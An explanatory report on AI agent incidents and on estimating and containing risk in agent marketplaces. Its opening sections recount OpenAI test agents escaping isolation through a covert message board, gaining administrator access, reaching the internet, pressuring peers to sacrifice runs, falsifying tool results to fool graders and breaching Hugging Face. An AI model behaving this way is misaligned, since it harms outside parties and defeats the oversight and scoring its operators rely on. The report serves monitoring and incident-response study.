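The Hugging Face attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret value as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they could all install software from the same internal repository. In May, during earlier training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the repository asking whether any other agent had it. Agents that found such notes added their own, and they came to use the repository to exchange messages.

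OpenAI had three warnings before the July attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet. On 27 June, a security tool detected something probing machines across the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the repository, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a replacement. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

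The responders had dealt with the flaws they knew about. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or why communication between the agents mattered, although responders had come across it a week earlier. It is therefore debatable whether the 14 days in the first row count as a time to detection. OpenAI shut down the message boards on 20 July, 69 days after the first message.

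A rule to stop the test after any contact between supposedly separate agents would have applied on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The responders had no such rule, and each alert on its own looked like an ordinary security problem in a test that was meant to involve hacking.

### The scale of the attack

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new tests. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

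Early on 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data and shared the method on the board. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents the reviewers looked at, all of which had already been using the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined quickly. By 13 July, agents had run their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live platform.

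### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort its security signals and then correlating them. It used language-model agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the log contained real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. When it announced the incident on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not which model they ran on.

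The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

An alert about a different attack led OpenAI to discover that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a security tool flagged their unusual requests. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and it warned Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail of the case, because OpenAI learned of its responsibility by asking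 Hugging Face to revoke credentials.

The matching credentials served the same purpose as the shared purchase number in the server marketplace. Once the companies compared a few identifiers, they made the connection within a day. Without the separate attack on 19 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

### What only became visible across the group

Many of the agents' actions looked different when the reviewers read them alongside those of other agents. One agent that joined on 9 July sent roughly 10% of the work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agent that started the board had passed its project and notes on to this one because it was running out of budget. Stopping either agent alone would probably not have ended the project.

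Some agents also persuaded others to give up their own runs. They looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that would give the group information but could make them fail their tasks. One reluctant volunteer appears to have agreed after another agent told it that the result would save hundreds of others. An operator who read only the volunteer's record might have seen a crash or a failed task, but such failures can cluster across the group. After one risky experiment, Wijk and colleagues counted seven agents that stopped within five minutes. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. They did not confirm that the experiment caused the stops, but an operator could easily set an alarm for clusters like this.

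Another clue was whether any model had ever solved the task. OpenAI found that none had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An operator could watch agents working on unsolved tasks more closely, or remove those tasks.

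No agent seems to have told a human about the attack. The reviewers searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered it and none that tried. Some of the Google DeepMind agents that worked on mathematical proofs did report cheating, but they had a channel for reporting it, while some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that they had nobody to notify. The models and tasks also differed, so the channel may not explain the whole difference. One of OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but its refusal could only have alerted someone who was reading its transcript.

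The transcripts were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of them, all apparently small tests. The agents were trying to mislead the software that scored them, and the reviewers found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different log from the one the reviewers received, but neither report explains the difference. A tamper-evident log would not expose these entries, because they were already false when they were recorded.

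Analysing so much material after the event took about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. That includes repeated experiments, so routine monitoring could cost far less. The reviewers had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the reviewers did not catch for some time. In one case, the analysis did not mention that an agent had plainly been deceptive.

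### Explanations and criticism

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to keep trying, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Its later analysis of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted messages would have missed this change.

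OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The reviewers think most agents were mainly looking for information about how the test would score them. They had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it labeled scoring information as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. The reviewers did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives often overlapped.

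The agents had already worked out the secret values they needed and could have passed by submitting them. But they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the values, a check OpenAI had not included. An investigator who expected the agents to take the easiest route to a high score would therefore not have predicted an attack on another company.

Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, a member of Hugging Face's staff, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That may help explain why the damage was limited, but the credentials were still stolen.

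Critics have focused on OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Responders knew about the message board in June and let the test continue, which supports this reading. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

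SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not, and recommends familiar protections such as short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts. These would have made the break-in harder, but they would not have shown OpenAI that hundreds of its separate tests had become one project.

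The independent review cannot show whether OpenAI responded well, because it did not cover the company's own investigation and safeguards. Fortune also notes that the review covered only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out all three earlier warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, but the reviewers say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones.

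### Changes to monitoring

OpenAI is extending its automatic review of models' written reasoning and actions, which had focused on internal programming work, to training and evaluation. It eventually wants to cover every model that is connected to tools. Its other announced changes include:

- notifying staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and paging them at any hour for the most serious ones;
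- pausing the activity if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false;
- developing tools that can halt every test of a given type, and stop a test automatically if nobody responds;
- adding sensors, decoys and regular checks that the controls still work;
- defining signs that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. Under the new time limits, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 13:03 unless they could show that the alarm was false.

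An alarm that took an hour would not always be fast enough. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their board 26 minutes after they first obtained internal data. An alarm triggered by that first access could have come too late to keep the credentials secret, but it would have left more than ten hours to stop the agents before they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and does not say how many false alarms the system produces. Earlier alerts had also reached people who did not see their importance. The new rule on coordination between agents is therefore at least as important as the extra alarms, and it comes closer to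 population-level monitoring than the other announced changes.

The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### What the incidents say about markets of agents

Most of these incidents happened during tests or training, so they cannot show how often agents in a market would behave this way. OpenAI's agents had fewer safeguards than its products, unusually large budgets and, in many cases, impossible tasks. In OpenAI's later experiments, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the company's products. OpenAI made this comparison itself, and customers also deploy agents with other software.

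The incidents also provide little evidence about exploitation between agents. Hugging Face was a company with ordinary security systems, not a weaker agent in a deal, like a buyer's agent that overpays by $600 for a server. The attacking agents nearly all ran on the same model and worked for the same principal, so there was hardly any capability gap among them. The closest they came to exploitation was pressing each other to give up runs, but many of the volunteers had little to lose because they had tasks they could not complete honestly.

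OpenAI governed every agent involved and could read their reasoning, which no marketplace operator can do with its members' agents. It still needed nine days and another company's records to trace the attack. Hugging Face could see only activity on its own systems, but it noticed the attack within three days. In an open environment, the affected party may therefore be the first to notice an attack, if it monitors its own systems and can find out whom to ask.

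The intervals in the table probably make detection look faster than it is, because they cover only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. Some of the missing cases may be less well known, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. If an exploited buyer never compares prices, the case would not appear in any such count.

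## Turning monitoring data into an estimate of risk

Harm builds up between the start of an incident and its containment, so a count of incidents doesn't show how much harm to expect. The operator of the server marketplace can combine the count with its other records:

expected harm = Σ (rate of events × time until containment × harm per unit of time).

The sum covers everyone exposed, divided into groups that face similar risks, such as buyers whose agents run on the same model. Suppose that about once every six months, a seller finds a flaw in agents that run on model W and overcharges 20 of them a day by $600 each until the operator stops it five days later. The expected harm to this group is 1/6 of an incident per month × 5 days × $12,000 per day, or $10,000 a month. A second group with half the rate of incidents and a fifth of the daily harm adds $1,000 a month.

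Multiplying the average daily harm by the average duration works only if long incidents do about as much harm per day as short ones. Suppose half of all incidents are blatant, cost $22,000 a day and last one day, while the other half are subtle, cost $2,000 a day and last nine days. The averages are $12,000 a day and five days, and multiplying them gives $60,000 per incident, but the true average is $20,000. For an instruction that spreads from agent to agent, the same method underestimates the harm, because the daily harm grows the longer the instruction lasts. An operator with enough records should average the total harm per incident instead.

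| Monitoring | Term it informs |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and confirmed alerts | Rate of events |
| Logs of injection attempts, together with attack tests | Rate of events, as attempts × share that succeed |
| Times of alerts and responses, and drills with planted cases | Time until containment |
| Price comparisons and cross-play | Harm per unit of time |
| Records of models, tools and contacts | Who is exposed, and which agents could fail together |

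The second row follows FAIR, a method from computer security. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, FAIR splits cyber risk into the frequency of threats, vulnerability to them and the size of the loss. If agents on model W receive 2,000 planted instructions a month and one in 12,000 succeeds, the rate is again one incident every six months.

A single drill can measure two terms in the risk estimate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads one number. Other agents then order materials, schedule overtime and book freight to match. Testers can plant this error in an isolated copy of the system, add up the resulting costs, and time how long a manager takes to trace the problem to its source.

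The rate also needs a stated unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can look safe per interaction but dangerous per year, because probability accumulates across people and time. If a failure occurs once in 10 million interactions, a marketplace with a million interactions a day would average about 36 failures a year.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

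Suppose the operator runs 10,000 test negotiations and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The operator can look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would probably have produced a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the general formula for N trials without a failure:

upper limit = 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

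For 10,000 trials, the limit is 0.0003. At a million interactions a day, a test with no failures is therefore compatible with as many as 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the operator would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day.

The formula assumes independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results that AI developers have reported, and finds that one of them came from repeated runs of a single task. If the 10,000 negotiations were 100 runs of each of 100 scenarios, and each scenario either always fails or never does, the operator effectively has only 100 independent trials and the limit is 3%. If a report gives a result of "0%" without the number of trials, the operator can't calculate a limit from it.

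Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. If a system passes all 520 test prompts, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 in favour of a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 in favour of 0.05% over 0.1%. For failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. Kaur concludes that establishing safety for such rare harms requires evidence other than benchmarks.

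Near misses can supply some of that evidence. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if no answer so far has been harmful, and then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the tenfold increase in queries moved the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 produces a harmful answer about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

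When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a remote risk from a likely one. But the method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and an attacker who invents a new kind of query breaks that assumption.

The Good-Turing estimate, first developed for unseen animal species, approximates the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 40 types have each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the chance is about 2%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit on this chance that stays valid when testers check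 it after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding agents, they needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10%. The estimated chance depends on how finely testers divide failures into types, and it doesn't measure how harmful a new type would be.

### A few known incidents and an unknown number of others

An operator with a short record can combine it with an earlier estimate of the incident rate. Suppose experience on similar marketplaces suggests 0.1 incidents a month, and the operator gives this estimate the weight of two incidents in 20 months, which statisticians write as a Gamma(2, 20 months) distribution. If the operator then sees three incidents in ten months, the updated estimate is five incidents in 30 months, or about 0.17 a month.

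The new record alone would give an estimate of 0.3 incidents a month. The combined estimate is still imprecise because there have been so few incidents, and there is a 90% probability that the true rate lies between 0.07 and 0.31. The combined estimate also depends on how much weight the operator gives the earlier one. If the operator had given it only the weight of one incident in ten months, the result would be 4/20, or 0.2.

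If the operator detects only a quarter of incidents, 10 months of monitoring give the same amount of information as 2.5 months of perfect monitoring. The correction depends on whether the earlier estimate counted every incident or only the detected ones.

| Assumption | Calculation | Incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| The operator detects every incident | (2 + 3) / (20 + 10) | 0.17 |
| It detects a quarter, and the earlier estimate covers all incidents | (2 + 3) / (20 + 2.5) | 0.22 |
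| It detects a quarter, and the earlier estimate has the same gap | (2 + 3) / (5 + 2.5) | 0.67 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since other marketplaces miss incidents too.

Missed incidents also last longer, because nobody contains them. If they run for 60 days before the seller moves on, while detected ones still end after five, the average duration rises from 5 days to about 46, and the expected harm rises from $10,000 to $370,000 a month. If the missed incidents are also subtler and cost only $2,000 a day, the expected harm is $70,000 a month. In both cases, unrecorded incidents cause most of the harm.

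The operator can estimate its detection rate by planting known cases, but the estimate is imprecise if it plants only a few. If it plants 20 and catches 5, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 9% to 49%, so the true number of incidents could be 2 to 12 times the number detected. Planted cases also resemble what the operator already knows, so its detection rate for new tricks is probably lower.

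Random checks by people avoid that bias. Li, Hays and colleagues tested a method in which a cheap automatic judge labels every session and people check a random sample to correct its errors. On average, the method needed 896 human labels instead of 3,045, but almost three times as many sessions. Random checks suit failures that occur in several percent of sessions, but not exploitation as rare as one deal in 10,000.

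### When many agents fail together

If 100 agents each fail on 1% of days and each failure costs $600, the average loss is $600 a day, whether the agents fail independently or all at once because they share a model. If they fail all at once, however, they lose $60,000 on 1% of days, a loss that is extremely unlikely when failures are independent.

| | Independent agents | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
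| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99% |
| Days with at least five failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Days on which all 100 fail | Practically none | 1% |
| Loss on such a day | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The more dangerous system also usually has the better record. Agents whose failures share one cause have an 82% chance of getting through 20 days without a failure, while independent agents would almost certainly have at least one. A month without failures is therefore weak evidence of safety when all the agents run on one model.

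Real agents fall between these extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly agents' errors correlate when they bet on the answers to questions. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4. Adding more barely helped, and 40 agents were worth about 1.5. Agents on different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them worth 2.2. The study used small open models and questions chosen to attract common misconceptions, so the exact numbers may not apply to purchasing agents.

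Using several providers may give less protection than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

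*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that such results depend on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions are compared. If one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others, even unrelated models will often choose it, so a 33% baseline is too low. Models that make the same errors on exam questions also may not be vulnerable to the same attacks, since many of GPT-Red's early attacks failed to transfer between models.

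An operator can test directly for shared weaknesses. Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest giving several fraud-detection agents the same transactions, including kinds of fraud they haven't seen before. If the agents disagree about familiar fraud but all confidently approve the same new scheme, they probably share a blind spot.

### What each method of analysis can support

Reid and colleagues (2025) ask of any method whether its results justify the conclusion that someone wants to draw, which they call validity. They distinguish five kinds:

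- content validity, whether the test covers the relevant cases;
- criterion validity, whether the result agrees with a trusted standard or a real outcome;
- construct validity, whether the test measures the intended quality;
- external validity, whether the result holds outside the test;
- consequential validity, whether the assessors have considered what happens if they are wrong.

Their guidance covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. External validity is harder to achieve on a marketplace because other companies choose and change the counterparties.

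Simulation can estimate a failure rate and show how an error spreads over many interactions. Its results apply less well to real deployments when the simulated agents have fewer tools, less time or tidier information than real ones. Adding detail doesn't necessarily solve this, because a more detailed simulation is harder to match to a particular deployment. Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor that grows with the uncertainty about the simulation. With a factor of five, a rate of 0.2% becomes 1%. Multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero, so when a simulation produces no failures, the operator should apply the factor to the upper limit on the failure rate. With the same factor of five, an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 becomes 15 in 10,000.

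A factor of five may be too small. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how often it would misbehave. The forecast for one behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The real rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher, mainly because the test software differed from the live product.

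Observing live agents avoids an artificial setting, but the data may not measure what they are meant to measure, as when an agent's written reasoning doesn't match its action. If a language model classifies the records, the operator has to check its labels against human ones, and repeat the check whenever the agents, their tasks or the classifying model change.

An observed rate or loss is hard to interpret without a baseline. The baseline might be a single agent doing the same work, a human team, the best possible result or the system's own past performance. Past performance is the easiest to obtain, but if sellers were already exploiting buyers when the records began, the resulting losses will look normal.

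Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, improves content validity because it reaches situations that normal use rarely produces. It can estimate how often an attack succeeds, but not how often anybody will try it. A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attack works more often against unsafe systems than against safe ones. In an example from Kaur, an attack works on 90% of attempts against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one, so a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts to shift the odds as much.

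Because each method has different weaknesses, Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend moving from simulation to isolated tests, then to a limited pilot and finally to monitored deployment. If a pilot produces ten times the simulated failure rate, the operator should find out why before expanding the system.

### Signals that move before the harm does

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before losses appear. Three candidates follow from the formula:

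- A widening capability gap may raise the share of attacks that succeed and the loss on each deal.
- A rise in injection attempts raises the rate of events if the share that succeed stays the same. With 4,000 attempts a month instead of 2,000, the operator should expect an incident every three months instead of every six.
- Concentration on one model raises the worst case without changing the average. A simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen agents share a model. If three models have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the chance is 34%, and it rises to 54% if the shares become 70%, 20% and 10%. Begin and colleagues propose that platforms monitor the number of independent agents that their population is worth.

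Each of these can mislead. One account can send thousands of useless injections, while a skilled attacker may need only a few. A count can also miss a rise in severity, as it would have in OpenAI's training run.

Nobody appears to have shown that any of the three predicts losses in a market of agents. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who compared forecasts from simulations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with what happened after a model's release, and also examined earlier releases in retrospect. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests of difficult prompts also covered, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

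Across all 20 kinds, though, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially, but an operator doesn't know in advance which rates those will be. The study also covered only one company's models in conversations with people, and it measured misbehaviour, not any harm that resulted.

A marketplace could test its own indicators in the same way, by recording a forecast each month and later checking whether it predicted losses better than a forecast of no change. At 0.17 incidents a month, a single marketplace would take about ten years to record 20 incidents. Several marketplaces would have to pool their records to get an answer while the same agents are still in use.

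### Whether to put numbers on rare and novel harms

Engineers have estimated the risk of rare disasters since at least 1975, when a study of American nuclear reactors broke meltdowns into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues, who draw on a workshop with 22 experts, explain that this method fits AI badly because it requires a list of the ways a system can fail, and nobody can write a complete list for general-purpose agents in an open environment. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that probability loses much of its meaning when people cannot list the possible outcomes.

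An event with a one-in-10-million chance of happening each month and a cost of $1 trillion adds $100,000 a month to the expected harm, nine times as much as the two groups of buyers in the first example. No feasible test could distinguish that probability from zero or from a probability ten times as high. Li, Hays and colleagues concede that sampling cannot put an upper bound on the expected harm from unseen failures if a single failure can be arbitrarily bad.

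More elaborate statistics don't remove the difficulty. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), statistical guarantees about agents hold only under modelling assumptions that audits do not test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called quantitative methods very useful but found significant limitations in them.

Supporters of estimates reply that companies and regulators will make decisions about these risks anyway, and that unstated guesses are harder to criticise than stated ones. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that assigns each risk to a broad band and records the assumptions behind it, instead of calculating a single probability. *Dark Speculation* proposes that experts first invent detailed scenarios and then assign losses and probabilities to them. This can reveal neglected dangers, but the probabilities remain the experts' judgements, and the estimates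 omit any scenario that nobody imagined.

The reply is convincing for recurring harms such as overcharging. The marketplace's estimates ranged from $10,000 to $370,000 a month, mostly because of different assumptions about missed incidents. That range is too wide for setting a budget, but the reason for it suggests that the operator should measure its detection rate first. The operator can also adopt any measure that is worth its cost even at the $10,000 estimate, without waiting for a more precise one.

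For a disaster without precedent, the range of expert estimates mainly reflects how much the experts disagree. Adding its midpoint to the monthly total would combine a guess with well-measured losses and obscure them, so the operator should report such scenarios separately, with their assumptions.

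## Choosing precautionary measures

Suppose an alarm suggests that attackers have taken over several sellers' agents on the server marketplace. If the alarm is genuine and the operator does nothing, buyers will lose $200,000 an hour for five hours. The operator can halt trading for an hour, which gives its staff time to remove the agents but costs $20,000 in lost and delayed business. The halt would take effect an hour into the attack, so it would prevent 80% of the loss.

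Let p be the probability that the alarm is genuine, L the loss if nobody acts, C the cost of the measure and e the share of the loss it prevents. The expected cost is pL without the halt and C + p(1 − e)L with it. The halt is therefore cheaper on average if

p > C / (eL).

Here the limit is 20,000 / (0.8 × 1,000,000), or 2.5%, so the operator should halt trading even if 19 out of 20 such alarms are false. Only 0.9% of the raw alerts in the earlier monitoring example were correct, which is below this limit, but the alerts that passed a second check would meet it.

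Delay reduces e, which raises the limit. If the halt took effect three hours into the attack, it would prevent only 40% of the loss, and the limit would double to 5%.

Whether to halt trading also depends on whose losses the operator counts. Buyers lose money in an attack, while the marketplace loses fees during a halt. An operator that counted only its own losses might never halt trading, so the marketplace's members have reason to agree on a rule for halting before an attack happens.

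### Rules that ignore probability

Some decision rules do not require p, which is attractive when nobody trusts the estimate. Under maximin, the operator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the operator works out the most by which each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, then picks the option with the smallest such shortfall.

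| | Cost if genuine | Cost if false | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | $220,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 |
| No halt | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $780,000 |

Under either rule, the operator would halt trading at any probability above zero, even one in a billion. With two options and two possible situations, using maximin is equivalent to setting p to 100% in the expected-cost formula, and using minimax regret is equivalent to setting it to 50%. The rules disagree only about more expensive measures. If the halt cost $500,000, an operator using maximin would still order it, but one using minimax regret would not.

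Halting on every alarm, however unlikely it is to be genuine, becomes expensive when alarms are frequent. If 40 alarms a month each have a 1% chance of being genuine, halting on all of them costs $800,000 but prevents an expected loss of only $320,000.

Maximin is better suited to other decisions. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapts three conditions from John Rawls under which it is reasonable: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, has little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and faces an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the bad outcomes must be realistic. A decision about whether to let untested agents control a power grid might meet these conditions. The marketplace alarm does not, because the operator can estimate p from its records and the buyers can recover from the loss.

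### The precautionary principle

Governments and courts call rules of very different strength the "precautionary principle". Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration is a weak version. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it forbids using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is compatible with the formula, because the operator cannot dismiss an alarm as unproven but may still reject a measure that is not cost-effective.

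In a 2000 communication, the European Commission asked that precautionary measures be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and open to revision as evidence arrives. Two years later, the EU's Court of First Instance applied the precautionary principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, upholding a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although nobody had proved harm to people. But it also held that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

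The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, is stronger and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Owners would have to show that their agents were harmless before the agents could enter the marketplace. Testing cannot show that, so a strict reading would close the marketplace. Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precaution, because precautions have dangers of their own. For example, halting trading could delay a purchase by a hospital whose servers have failed.

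The formula is still useful when p is in dispute, because the operator can calculate the limit without knowing p and then ask whether anyone would defend a probability below it. This works for the $1,000,000 attack but badly for the largest imaginable losses. With L at $1 trillion, the limit for the same halt falls to one in 40 million, and a sufficiently alarming story would justify almost any measure. The requirement in *Pfizer* for some evidence of a real risk protects against this, but it sometimes means acting too late on an unprecedented danger.

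### When to wait for more information

The operator can also check the alarm before acting. Suppose a check takes 30 minutes, always gives the right answer and costs very little. If the attack is real, waiting adds $100,000 to the loss.

| Choice | Cost if genuine | Cost if false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Halt for a full hour | $220,000 | $20,000 |
| Check first, then halt if genuine | $320,000 | $0 |
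| Halt, check during the halt, reopen after 30 minutes if false | $220,000 | $10,000 |

A full hour's halt is now better than checking first only if p exceeds about 17%, although it was better than doing nothing at 2.5%. If the operator can reopen trading early, halting during the check is the best choice when p is above 9%. Below that, the operator should check while trading continues.

Checking first is attractive here because the loss builds up slowly. If the attackers could take the whole $1,000,000 in the half hour a check takes, waiting would be useless, and the operator should halt at once whenever p exceeds about 1.3%.

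Reversibility also matters when choosing a precaution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974, using the example of developing a natural area, that an irreversible step has a drawback that is easy to overlook, because it removes the chance to use later information. This favours halting early, since a halt is easy to undo and the theft of a password is not. The same argument can count against a precaution, because permanently banning a seller or erasing an agent's memory may destroy the evidence that would have cleared the seller or agent.

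OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. As in the Wingspread Statement, the burden of proof is on those who want to continue, but only after an alert and only for the affected activity. The rule is better suited to harms that take hours than to password theft, which can be over in minutes.

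### What the operator can change

A protective measure can change the capability gap, the interaction, a particular agent or the whole system.

| What it changes | Measure | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Stronger agent for the weaker side | Higher model fees | The other side upgrades too |
| Capability gap | Disclosure of each agent's model and test results | Loss of trade secrets | Attackers learn which buyers are weak |
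| Interaction | Human approval of large purchases | Staff time | Reviewers approve by reflex |
| Interaction | Cooling-off period | Delay and price changes | Buyers do not notice that they overpaid |
| Interaction | Rate limit | Slower trade for busy honest agents | Attackers use many accounts |
| Interaction | Exposure limit | Loss of some large deals | Small losses with one cause add up |
| One agent | Quarantine | Lost business if the suspicion is wrong | The agent has already passed on its instructions |
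| One agent | Restricted access to a capability | Blocked legitimate work | Attackers use another model |
| Whole system | Circuit breaker | Lost trade for everyone | Traders rush to act before the halt |
| Whole system | Pause in training or deployment | Delay and lost ground to rivals | The cause is still there afterwards |

Reid and colleagues stress that the measures available to each party depend on the tier of governance. A buyer can require approval for its own agent's purchases anywhere, but only the marketplace can impose a cooling-off period on both sides.

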